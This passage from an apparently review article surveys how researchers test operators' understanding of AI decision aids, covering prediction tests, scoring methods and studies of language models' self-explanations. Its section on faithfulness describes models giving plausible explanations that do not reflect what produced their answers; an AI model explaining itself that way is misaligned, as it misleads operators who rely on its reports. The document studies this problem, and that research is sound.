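- check that at least one of them knows each important fact (knowledge distribution)

Cooke found that teams often learned more about one another's roles over time, and that this learning was associated with better performance. She also argued for having the whole team answer together, so that the test would include the effects of leadership and personality. For example, a confident doctor might talk the engineer out of a correct answer, as might also happen at work. According to Andrews and colleagues, very few researchers have tested teams this way.

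Researchers who compare a person's answers with an AI's must also distinguish similarity from accuracy. In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2022) had 90 participants judge whether a probe could land safely on Mars. An AI "mission computer" then gave its verdict, and the researchers used agreement between the participants' and the AI's first verdicts as a rough measure of shared situation awareness. Participants who had seen information about satellites, dust storms and the entry angle tended to agree with the AI 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 60% to 85% for those who had not.

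However, as the researchers acknowledge, the AI was always right, so agreeing with it was the same as being correct. They also report that the information reduced over-reliance, but participants could not have accepted wrong advice because the AI never gave any.

### Whether an AI has a mental model to compare

Researchers disagree about whether an AI can share a mental model. Jonker and colleagues (2010) defined the concept so that people and AI agents would be interchangeable. Under their definition, two team members share a mental model to the extent that they give the same answers to questions about the task and the team, whether or not those answers are accurate. Andrews and colleagues also apply the concept to AI, and they consider any expectations a system produces about its environment or teammates relevant if they lead to useful anticipation. But they add that nobody has thoroughly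 worked out what it means for an artificial system to have a mental model.

In their 2022 review, Andrews and colleagues criticize work that treats a shared mental model as something one team member can have alone. Scheutz and colleagues (2017) proposed a framework that lets a robot represent its human teammates' knowledge and workload, and Gervits and colleagues (2020) tested it between robots. Andrews and colleagues object that sharing is a relation between team members, so researchers can't tell whether even a detailed robot model of a person is shared until they elicit the person's own model and compare the two. At the time of the review, they knew of no study that had taken measurements from both the human and AI members of a team.

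Other researchers avoid saying that AI has a mental model in the ordinary sense. In *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, Walsh (2023) puts the AI's "mental model" in quotation marks and uses the term for a way of inferring a person's decision strategy from recorded behavior. Walsh found that teams did better when the person and the AI each had a model of the other, but the effects were mixed when only one of them had a model.

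A language model can now answer the same questionnaire as the operator, although Andrews and colleagues wrote that an AI cannot take part in an interview. Its answers may not describe what drives its behavior. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, doubt that mutual knowledge and beliefs are a sensible goal for people and language models. A model may adopt its partner's words for things simply because language models tend to repeat wording. Their benchmark therefore uses a puzzle that the person and the AI can solve only by coordinating their actions. The six models that Chen, Lu and colleagues tested had limited success in predicting the reasoning that participants reported, which suggests that language models also have trouble inferring what people are thinking.

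A tester can assess an operator without settling this dispute. If the aid does not read social workers' notes, a doctor who thinks it does is mistaken, whether or not the aid believes anything. Andrews and colleagues point out that when an AI's behavior is fixed, there is a correct set of expectations for the person to adopt, so the question is whether the person's expectations are accurate.

When an AI acts on assumptions about its operator, it is useful to compare those assumptions with the operator's own answers. Suppose a planning system stops showing weather warnings because its records show that the operator always checks the forecast, but she has stopped checking because she expects the system to warn her. A tester can find this mismatch by checking the system's stored assumption against her answer. For this comparison, it is enough to call the assumption a machine representation.

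### An experiment with one person and two AI agents

In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh (2025) varied whether the models in a hierarchical human-agent team were compatible. Their 80 online participants managed relief for a storm-struck city, placing food and a generator on a map in each of 12 tasks. One AI agent suggested a site for the food, and the other suggested a site for the generator. Each also combined information about flooding and no-go areas into a summary map.

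There were four groups of 20 participants. In two groups the agents had compatible models, meaning they showed identical summary maps. In the other two their maps conflicted. One group in each condition received a "team model" of the agents, which was a set of instructions explaining the agents' inconsistencies and how these affected the maps. The researchers measured the quality of the chosen sites, the time taken, how often participants opened the information sources, and how often they agreed with the agents, rightly or wrongly. Participants also rated their workload and the agents.

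The instructions made no detectable difference to decision quality when the agents were compatible, but when the agents conflicted, participants without the instructions chose better sites on average. In both conditions, participants with the instructions decided faster, opened fewer information sources and agreed with the agents more often, but they were no better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. They also reported less mental demand and effort when the agents conflicted.

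Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the conflicting maps made uninstructed participants more vigilant, while the instructions initially gave instructed participants an "illusion of understanding". They emphasize that instructed participants improved significantly over the 12 tasks, by about 1.0 point per task, while the uninstructed participants' gain of about 0.6 was not significant. But each estimate has an uncertainty of 0.4, so the two groups may have improved at the same rate.

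The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of compatibility, because participants in the two conditions didn't have equal access to correct information. The compatible agents' shared map was wrong on 6 of the 12 tasks, and on those tasks participants had no correct version, much like someone relying on Operators A and B. The conflicting agents took turns being wrong, so a careful participant could still find the correct map.

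They also did not measure the mental models that the instructions were supposed to create. Participants had to pass a questionnaire about the task, but it came before the instructions about the agents. The instructed participants may have understood the agents well and checked too little, or they may have misunderstood what they read. Pausing a few tasks to ask participants which agent's map was wrong and how they could tell would have helped distinguish these explanations.

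## Asking operators to predict what the AI will do

Operators' predictions of what an AI aid will do are easier to score than their descriptions of it, which a tester has to judge against a reference description. For example, a tester can show a doctor a patient's record, ask whether the aid will flag the patient as likely to be readmitted, and then run the aid. Any two testers will agree on whether the prediction was right, and the doctor needs no technical vocabulary.

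A prediction is correct if it matches what the aid does, even when the aid is wrong. A doctor who knows nothing about the aid can often predict correctly by saying what she expects to happen to each patient, because the aid is usually right too. A well-designed prediction test has to distinguish her from a doctor who understands the aid.

### Forward and counterfactual prediction

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described two prediction tasks that researchers still use. In forward prediction, which they call forward simulation, a person sees a new input and an explanation and predicts the AI's output. In counterfactual prediction, the person sees an input, the AI's output and an explanation of that output, and predicts how a change to the input would affect the output.

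In a forward test, the doctor might read a new patient's record and predict whether the aid will flag him. In a counterfactual test, she might learn that the aid flagged a patient with three admissions this year, read the feature attribution, and predict whether the aid would still flag him with only one. Operators face this kind of counterfactual question at work whenever a record changes.

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of the counterfactual task, the person has to say what must change for the AI to produce a desired output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead show people an altered input and ask what the AI will do with it, because this is easier to run on a large scale. Their version is also easier to pass by guessing, since someone who answers at random will get half of the two-choice questions right but will seldom find a change that flips the output. Doshi-Velez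 and Kim's version takes more work to score, because many different changes may be correct and the tester has to run the AI on each one.

Doshi-Velez and Kim classify both tasks as simplified substitutes for experiments in which people do real work with the system, such as doctors making diagnoses. The substitutes are cheaper and don't need doctors, but when the paper was written, researchers did not yet know which ones reflect performance on the real task. People who predict an AI well do not necessarily make better decisions with it.

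### Measuring the effect of an explanation

One prediction score shows how well an operator can predict the aid today. To find out whether an explanation helped her, the tester needs a score from before she saw it. Hase and Bansal's forward test has four phases:

1. In the learning phase, the participant studies 16 examples, each with the correct answer and the AI's output but no explanation.
2. In the baseline test, she predicts the AI's output on 16 or 32 new cases and cannot look back at the examples.
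3. She returns to the same 16 examples, which now come with explanations.
4. In the second test, she predicts the outputs for the same new cases again.

The effect of the explanations is the second score minus the first. A participant who gets 20 of 32 cases right before seeing the explanations and 24 afterwards improves from 62.5% to 75%, a gain of 12.5 percentage points.

In the counterfactual test, which has no separate learning phase, participants see a case, its correct answer, the AI's output and an altered version of the case, and predict the AI's output for the altered version. They then repeat the task on the same cases with an explanation of each original output.

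Hase and Bansal attribute any gain on the second forward test to the explanations, but some of it could come from practice. By then, participants have studied the examples twice and seen all the questions before, and no group repeated the test without explanations. A tester can add such a group and subtract its gain. If people with explanations improve by 11 points and people without them improve by 6, the explanations account for about 5. Practice was probably a minor factor in Hase and Bansal's results, since several kinds of explanation produced changes close to zero. But some explanations may have confused people and cancelled out their gains from practice.

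### Four safeguards

Hase and Bansal's tests were the first to combine four design choices that each prevent people from scoring well, or explanations from looking useful, for the wrong reason.

The cases in the test must differ from the cases in the explanations, because many explanations give away the answer. LIME, a common feature-attribution method, comes with the AI's estimated probability for the case, so anyone who sees it can read off the output. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same cases in both. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a forward-prediction experiment, instead hid the AI's classification during the test, so that participants had to infer it from the explanation. This works only if the explanation doesn't reveal the classification by itself. A feature attribution with large positive numbers and small negative ones would reveal it.

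A test of whether explanations help operators predict the AI must include a comparison group that sees the same examples without explanations, because people can learn a lot from examples alone. A doctor who sees the AI flag eight patients with repeated admissions, with an explanation each time, may work out the pattern from the cases themselves. If a tester compares her with someone who has seen no examples, the tester will wrongly credit the explanations.

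The test must also contain equal numbers of cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong. Suppose the AI chooses between two outputs and is right 90% of the time. An operator who always gives the correct answer will match the AI on 90% of ordinary cases, even if she knows nothing about the AI. On a balanced test, her score falls to 50%. The table compares her with a hypothetical operator who has some idea of where the AI fails.

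| Operator | Predicts correctly when the AI is right | Predicts correctly when the AI is wrong | Score on ordinary cases | Score on a balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the true answer every time | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Knows some of the AI's weaknesses | 85% | 70% | 83.5% | 77.5% |

On ordinary cases, an operator who knows nothing about the AI can score above chance by predicting the correct answer. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so a participant who always predicted the correct answer, or always predicted the same output, would score 50%. In their counterfactual test, half of the alterations changed the AI's output.

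Balancing only makes sense if the AI's errors follow a pattern that an operator could know. If the vehicle aid omitted route conditions at random, nobody could foresee which missions it would get wrong. Even an operator who understood the aid perfectly could do no better than predict the better plan every time, and she would score 50% on a balanced test. Before using a balanced test, the tester should check that someone who can consult the reference description scores above 50%. Reporting the scores for right and wrong cases separately, as in the table, also helps, because a balanced score does not show how often the operator would predict correctly at work.

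Testers can also stop people from using their own knowledge by choosing a task they know nothing about. The participants in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* could not rely on domain knowledge or visual intuition, so anyone who predicted the AI better than chance must have learned something about its decision rule. However, this design does not show how a doctor combines her medical knowledge with her understanding of the aid.

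Finally, participants must answer every question. If they can skip cases, an explanation that applies to very few of them will get a high score. For example, a rule might let a doctor predict the aid's output for only 5 of 40 patients. She scores 100% if she answers only those five, but about 56% (22 or 23 right) if she has to answer all 40 and guesses the rest.

When operators must always make a prediction, their answers mix knowledge with guesswork, but people also disagree about which questions an explanation settles. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), annotators could mark a question as unsettled by the explanation. Even after a qualifying exam, they agreed only moderately on one set of questions and less on another. A tester could instead require a prediction every time and then ask the operator whether she knew or guessed.

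### What Hase and Bansal found

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They excluded three and tested ten others a second time with different material, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 responses. The students predicted the output of one of two kinds of AI. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative (text), and the other used personal records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year (tabular data).

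The students saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME gave weights to words or facts, and Anchor gave a rule. The prototype method, which classifies each new case by comparing it with stored ones, showed the most similar stored case. The decision-boundary method showed step by step how to alter the case until the output flipped. A composite combined all four. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the same responses grouped first by kind of data and then by kind of test.

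| Explanation | Text | Tabular data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Of these changes, only those for LIME on tabular data (*p* = .014) and prototypes on counterfactual tests (*p* = .032) are statistically significant. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2 to 20 points for LIME and about 1 to 18 for prototypes. Even if no explanation had any effect, about one of the 20 estimates would, on average, pass the 5% threshold by chance.

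The sample is small for such a wide comparison, with about four tests for each combination of explanation and data. On a test with 16 questions, an improvement of 11 percentage points is fewer than two extra correct answers. The researchers advise caution in interpreting the results and say some of the other methods may work too. The study is good evidence that explanations don't reliably produce large gains, but much weaker evidence about which kind is best.

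Prototypes helped on the counterfactual test but not on the forward one. Hase and Bansal suggest that explanations may help only when people can see them next to the case they are judging. Some students also said they struggled to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples. A low forward score can therefore mean that an operator has forgotten the explanation, which matters less if she will have it on her screen at work.

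One of the failed explanations shows that a true statement about the AI may not tell operators enough to predict what it will do. The AI rated a review that called a film "bittersweet" as positive, and Anchor explained that this word made a positive rating very likely. When the word was changed to "teary", along with a few other edits, the AI rated the review negative. Students who had seen various kinds of explanation predicted this correctly only 7 times out of 13. Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it can't be used to predict the rating of a review without it. Similarly, a doctor who learns that two admissions are enough for a high-risk rating still doesn't know how the aid rates a patient who has had one.

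The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each explanation showed why the AI had reached its output. These ratings did not predict whether a student would answer the counterfactual question correctly. For text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for tabular data was almost the same. The researchers acknowledge that these ranges allow for a modest relationship. But the composite explanations received some of the highest ratings without clearly improving predictions.

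*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the before-and-after design to language models' explanations of their own behaviour, with both people and language models making the predictions. Language models cost less than human participants, but they can bypass the explanation, according to the full title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026).

### Learning to predict an image classifier

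Two experiments with image classifiers give little reason to expect that operators will quickly learn to predict an AI by watching it without explanations. In one, by Bos and colleagues in 2019, people did not learn to predict the classifier over several trials. They tended to assume that it saw pictures the way they did.

Some of the same researchers tried again with more information. In *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label a picture related to baseball. Each person judged three blocks of 20 pictures and learned the classifier's answer after each picture. In the last two blocks, one group also saw four "neighbours" of each picture, the images most similar to it in the features the classifier used. The table shows the average number of correct predictions out of 20.

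| Group | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Picture and neighbours (from block 2) | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

Glasgow and colleagues report that the neighbours significantly improved predictions, and the difference in the last block is clear. But the classifier was right on 14 of the 20 pictures in every block. Almost everyone could recognize baseball, so a participant who assumed the classifier was always right would have scored about 14. The group without neighbours never reached that score, and the group with neighbours beat it by 0.3 of a picture.

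An average of 14.3 could come from people who predicted all 14 correct labels and almost none of the six errors, or from people who predicted 10 of the correct labels and more than four of the errors, and so knew much more about when the classifier fails. Balancing solves this problem. Separate scores for the pictures the classifier labelled correctly and those it labelled incorrectly would also distinguish the two groups.

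The neighbours may also have helped participants guess each answer without teaching them how the classifier worked. Participants did better when more of the neighbours belonged to the category the classifier was about to choose. Someone could get this benefit just by picking the most common category among the neighbours, and would lose it once the neighbours were removed. A final block without neighbours would have shown whether people had learned anything lasting about the classifier.

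Participants who saw the neighbours also became worse at recognizing baseball themselves, dropping from 98.9% to between 92% and 93.5%, while the other group stayed at about 98%. An operator who has to catch the classifier's mistakes needs to judge independently of it. A tester who gives operators new information about an AI should therefore also check how well they do the task without the AI's help.

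Participants' written comments suggest what the better predictors had learned. One said that bats and gloves mattered less than the field and the players' uniforms. Weaker predictors often found no pattern.

### Scoring predictions when there are many possible actions

Predictions are easy to score when a classifier has only two outputs, but many AI systems choose among dozens of actions. A person who predicts the AI's second choice understands it better than one who predicts its thirtieth. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) shows how much information researchers lose by marking both predictions as wrong.

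In one study, 86 participants watched an AI play a game like noughts and crosses, on a board of 36 squares with four in a row to win. Participants then predicted four of its moves. Some saw charts of how the AI had scored the squares on earlier moves, in various combinations, and a control group saw none. On the four moves, 10, 3, 3 and 80 participants named the right square. With almost everybody wrong on the first three and right on the fourth, the researchers found no significant differences between the groups.

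Right-or-wrong scoring missed some of what the participants knew. Three correct answers out of 86 is about what blind guessing would produce on a board with just over 30 empty squares, but on the second move, 53 participants chose the same square, which was one of the four that the AI rated most highly.

Koujalgi and colleagues propose two measures that give predictions partial credit, based on the AI's score for each option. Loss in value is the AI's score for the action it took minus its score for the action the person predicted. Loss in rank is the number of places between those two actions when the options are ranked by score. For both measures, zero is a perfect prediction and higher numbers are worse.

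Suppose a route planner gives four routes scores of 120, 100, 60 and −40, and therefore chooses the first. An operator who predicts the third has a loss in value of 120 − 60 = 60 and a loss in rank of 3 − 1 = 2. Predicting the second would give losses of 20 and 1.

The same mistake can seem more or less serious depending on whether it is measured by loss in rank or loss in value. In one decision from another game the researchers analyzed, the options were worth 31, −28, −284 and −313 points to the AI. Each step down the list adds 1 to the loss in rank, but the loss in value grows by 256 points from the second option to the third and by only 29 from the third to the fourth. Loss in value reflects how much worse each option is, though a few disastrous options can dominate an operator's average. Loss in rank is safer when the scores have no clear meaning.

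Another measure, rank-biased overlap, compares two whole rankings based on how many options they share in the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, with most weight given to agreement near the top. It ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. Koujalgi and colleagues used it to compare the AI's ranking of the squares with a ranking based on how many participants in a group had predicted each one.

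The standard formula gave odd results when the participants' list was short. One group unanimously predicted the correct fourth move but scored only 0.57, because its list contained a single square. Another group scored 0.65, although some of its members had chosen the AI's third-best square. The modified version stops penalizing a list once it has run out of options, and gives the two groups 1.0 and 0.955. The measure relies on a group's votes, so to use it for one operator, a tester would have to ask her to rank several options.

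These measures showed only one significant difference that right-or-wrong scoring had missed. On the first move, participants who saw one pair of charts made worse predictions than the other groups, with an average loss in rank of 15.4, compared with 10.6 for people who saw no charts. This could easily be chance, because the groups had only about 11 members each and the *p*-value was .042. Partial credit also doesn't help when a question is too easy or too hard. If nearly everybody recognizes a winning move, the scores will be close together however the tester calculates them.

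Partial credit requires access to the AI's scores for all, or at least enough, of the options, and many commercial aids show only their final recommendation. It also measures closeness by the AI's scores rather than by the consequences for the operator. Two routes might score 120 and 119 even though one passes through a town where a new intelligence report warns of an ambush. An operator who confuses them would get nearly full credit but might send a vehicle into danger. For an aid like this, the tester could group actions that call for the same response from the operator and count any prediction in the right group as correct.

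### Better descriptions without better predictions

The other game that Koujalgi and colleagues analyzed came from an earlier experiment, which tested both description and prediction. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues had 124 people with no AI training watch an agent make 14 decisions. For each decision, the agent's tank had to attack an object in one of four quadrants. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damaging friends.

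The study had four groups of participants. One saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the AI's output. Another saw reward bars, which showed the agent's estimate of the points it would get from each kind of outcome, such as destroying an enemy fort. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At every decision, participants predicted the agent's target and gave a reason before seeing what it did and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent worked.

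People who had seen both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than people who had seen neither. At three of the 14 decisions, however, they made the least accurate predictions of any group, while the people without explanations made the most accurate. Anderson and colleagues think participants with both explanations had too much to process, and some of those participants complained of confusion.

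The prediction scores are weak evidence of overload, though it may well be real. With four groups and 14 decisions, each group would come last three or four times by chance. When Koujalgi and colleagues reanalyzed the predictions using loss in value and loss in rank, they found no significant differences between the groups. The safest reading is that the combined explanations helped people describe the agent but made no detectable difference to how well they predicted what it would do. No group's predictions showed signs of improving over the 14 decisions.

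The accuracy of participants' predictions depended far more on the decision than on the explanation. Nearly everyone was right when there was only one enemy to attack. At two other decisions, where the agent chose an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, every group did no better than guessing. An average over all 14 decisions hides these differences. It also hides the most useful finding for someone supervising this agent, which is that it ignored enemy tanks unless no other enemy was left. Most people expected it to attack a tank that was threatening a friendly city. At one such decision, only 19 participants predicted correctly, and about two-thirds of them had seen the reward bars, which showed how little the agent stood to gain from attacking tanks.

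### Choosing cases that expose wrong beliefs

Participants' reasons in this experiment show that a person can predict correctly from a false belief. One participant who received no explanations correctly predicted which enemy the agent would attack, reasoning that it had the lowest health. But the designers had meant the agent to prefer large, healthy targets. When a tank appeared, the same participant expected the agent to attack it, partly because of its low health, although the agent was indifferent to tanks. The first prediction alone would have suggested that this participant understood the agent.

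A tester can reduce this risk by choosing cases in which different beliefs lead to different predictions. In the invented missions below, the vehicle aid chooses between vehicles X and Y, and X is slightly better if nothing interferes. The tester has already run the aid and knows its recommendations. The last three columns show what an operator would predict under each of three false beliefs.

| Mission | Aid recommends | She thinks any storm on the map counts | She thinks the aid reads intelligence reports | She thinks the aid ignores weather |
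|---|---|---|---|---|
| No storms or reports | X | X | X | X |
| Storm near X, but off its route | X | Y | X | X |
| Report of an ambush on X's route | X | X | Y | X |
| Storm on X's route | Y | Y | Y | X |

Each false belief leads to one wrong prediction, so all three operators score 75%. Only the pattern of their answers shows what each one has misunderstood and needs explained. All of them predict the mission without storms or reports correctly, so a test with only such missions would give everyone full marks.

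One mission per belief is too few to reveal a misconception reliably, because an operator may predict wrongly out of carelessness or correctly by luck. Operators are unlikely to produce a consistent pattern by accident over five or six missions of each kind, mixed so that they can't spot the design.

Asking for a reason after each prediction can reveal beliefs that the tester did not anticipate, but it takes time. Anderson and colleagues allowed eight minutes for most decisions, and then had to sort the written answers into categories. Asking for reasons may also miss people who have learned to predict the AI but cannot say how. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* asked participants to state the AI's decision rule as well as predict its decisions, to compare the two. An operator who predicts well on missions like those in the table but cannot state the rule has probably learned it anyway.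 If she can state the rule but mispredicts the ambush mission, she may have memorized the briefing without working out what it means for the next mission.

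## Testing language models' explanations of themselves

A language model used as a decision aid can write out reasons for its own answers. Suppose the readmission aid rates a patient as high-risk and adds, "He lives alone and has missed two appointments, so nobody may notice if he gets worse." The doctor will probably generalize from this and expect a high rating for the next patient who lives alone and misses appointments, and a lower one for a man whose daughter lives with him.

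Her expectations will be wrong if the note has little to do with how the aid reached the rating. Language models learn to explain by imitating the way people explain human decisions, so the aid can write the reasons a good doctor would give even if something else in the record produced the rating.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and simulatability

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen and colleagues distinguish an explanation's faithfulness and simulatability from its plausibility, which is how highly people rate the explanation based on its facts and logic.

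The note about the lonely patient is plausible, but it is not faithful if the aid was responding to the number of medicines he takes. It might still help the doctor predict other ratings if patients who live alone also tend to take many medicines, but it would mislead her about a patient who lives alone and doesn't. A faithful explanation can also be useless for prediction. Chen and colleagues give the example of a printout of all the model's internal weights, which is perfectly faithful but meaningless to a human reader.

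Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody has a true account of the model's reasons to compare the explanation with. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, checked whether models behaved consistently with their own explanations. They concluded that such explanations cannot generally be trusted, because the results varied so much with the model and the task. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model may give different answers and explanations for the same input on different runs, so a mismatch on one run proves little. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, quote Anthropic's 2025 statement about its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the company had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning.

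Simulatability is easier to test, because the tester doesn't need to know the model's true reasons.

### Inferring other answers from an explanation

Chen and colleagues were the first to test free-form written explanations in this way. In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people rarely eat pork. A reader would infer that GPT-4 would also say pork belly is hard to find there, but when asked, it said the opposite. The explanation was factually sound, but it would mislead a reader about how GPT-4 answers a closely related question.

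The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models write follow-up questions that the explanation seems to bear on.
3. People read the original question, answer and explanation, and decide what answer they imply to each follow-up. If they imply none, the researchers drop that follow-up.
4. The model answers the remaining follow-ups, and the researchers compare its answers with the readers' inferences.

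Precision is how often readers are right about the follow-ups that an explanation settles. If an explanation settles six of ten follow-ups and the reader infers five correctly, its precision is 5/6, or 83%. Generality measures how varied the settled follow-ups are, and equals one minus their average pairwise similarity. If three follow-ups have pairwise similarities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the average is 0.4 and the generality is 0.6. "Humans do not consume meat" would score higher on generality than "Muslims do not consume pork", because it bears on a wider range of questions.

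An explanation needs both precision and generality. A note that only lets a doctor predict a model's ratings for near-copies of one patient may be very precise but teach her little. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the precision and generality scores, so a tester can't infer one from the other.

Readers often have to add their own knowledge to an explanation to predict the model's other answers. If the model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, they may infer that it will say pigs can, since pigs are omnivores. The model might not have learned that pigs are omnivores, and its answer would then contradict the reader's inference but not the explanation. Chen and colleagues still count this as an error, because checking which facts the model has learned for every question would be too laborious. This suits a test for operators, who also have only their own knowledge to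 rely on.

On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, where guessing would give 50%. There was no clear difference between having the model write its reasoning before the answer and having it explain the answer afterward. When the researchers forced a model to defend the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, which shows that the test can detect a very bad explanation.

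Across explanations of the same question, readers' plausibility ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02). Inconsistency among raters can't fully explain this, since their ratings correlated with one another at almost 0.4. So a hospital that chose an aid because its doctors liked the explanations would learn almost nothing about whether those explanations let the doctors anticipate the aid's ratings. The same applies to developers who train models to write explanations that people approve of.

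The test lacks a comparison with readers who saw no explanation, so a precision of 80% doesn't show how much the explanation contributed.

### Explanations of longer answers

Many AI aids write summaries or advice whose exact wording no reader could predict. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted the test by breaking each explanation into small units of information. If a model explains that a news summary should include the key event and quotations, and a new article contains both, the reader expects both in the new summary. Precision is the share of expected units that appear in the output, so a summary with three of four scores 75%.

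The researchers tried this with GPT-4 Turbo on news summaries and answers to patients' medical questions. Student annotators found 81% to 89% of the expected units in the summaries, but only 51% to 59% of the expected suggestions in the medical answers. The medical explanations were also much less general, scoring 0.20 to 0.26, compared with about 0.5 for the summary explanations.

Part of the difference comes from how the researchers set up the two tasks. They told the model to keep its explanations of summaries abstract, and almost any summary of a news story includes the key event, whatever the model says about its method. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of the units a reader would have expected anyway.

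The low medical score is also ambiguous because an explanation can leave out other things that would change the advice without being false. Limpijankit and colleagues imagine a user who has chest pain during exercise and is advised to exercise less hard. If he adds that he has started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might sensibly tell him to stop taking it. The method also worked less well on this task. GPT-4 Turbo broke down only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% of those for summaries. The human evaluation covered just 15 explanations of each type per task.

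### Information about the model or about the task

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without an explanation. They used 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single Wikipedia passage. Three small open models answered each question from the passage or replied that the answer wasn't there. GPT-5-mini then predicted their answers to the second question in each pair, once given only the answer to the first question and once given an explanation of that answer as well.

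The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer. A feature-attribution method identified the influential sentences and words by altering parts of the passage and recording how the output changed.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
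| Most influential sentence, quoted | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| That sentence and its most influential word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Rationale written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Influential sentence and word, reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word alone | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

When a language model rewrote the attribution results as a fluent sentence, most of the benefit of quoting the passage disappeared. A vendor who uses a language model to make feature attributions easier to read should check that the new version still contains what operators need.

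Step-by-step reasoning did far better than rationales written afterwards, although Chen and colleagues had found the two about equal. This may be because the reasoning passed on facts from the passage. Hong and Roth describe GPT-5-mini as receiving the passage, but the prompts in their appendix contain only the questions, the first answer and the explanation. If those prompts are complete, any explanation that quotes or paraphrases the passage gives GPT-5-mini facts it would otherwise lack. A random sentence from the passage raised exact matches for Llama by 4.5 points, more than Llama's own after-the-fact rationale did.

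One example shows how this can happen. The second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini predicted that the model would say 1890. With the reasoning, which stated that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would find no answer. The reasoning gave GPT-5-mini information about the passage, but not necessarily about how the model reasons.

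Hong and Roth tested this by showing GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when predicting Llama's answers and an average of 18.2 points when predicting those of the other two models. This difference overstates how specific the reasoning was to Llama, because Mistral's answers were harder to predict from any model's reasoning, including its own. This table gives a fairer comparison, using different sources of reasoning to predict the same model.

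| Model to predict | With its own reasoning | With the other models' reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | +24.0 | +19.0 (Mistral's), +22.8 (Qwen's) |
| Mistral | +18.4 | +16.3 (Llama's), +17.4 (Qwen's) |
| Qwen | +22.3 | +20.1 (Llama's), +21.8 (Mistral's) |

On average, reasoning written by another model gave 87% to 94% of the gain that came from the model's own reasoning. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the task, and only about one to three points depended on which model had written the reasoning.

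Similarly, if the aid's rationale includes a poor kidney result that a doctor had overlooked, she may predict the aid's next rating better simply because she knows more about the patient. That information is useful to her, but her higher score would not be evidence that she understood the aid.

### Do models know something about themselves?

Mayne and colleagues reduced this problem by including in each question all the information the model had about the case. Most of their questions described people from existing datasets, such as heart patients and bank customers. A model answered a yes-or-no question about one person and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer about a second person, who differed from the first in at most two recorded facts. They made predictions with and without the explanation, and received full descriptions of both people each time.

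The researchers express the benefit as a share of the improvement that was possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the accuracy of predictions from 70% to 80%, it gains 10 of the 30 percentage points that were missing, or 33%. Zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative figure means it made predictions worse. Dividing by the missing points allows a fairer comparison between models that are easy and hard to predict. But when a model is already very predictable, the divisor is small, so chance can change the result a lot.

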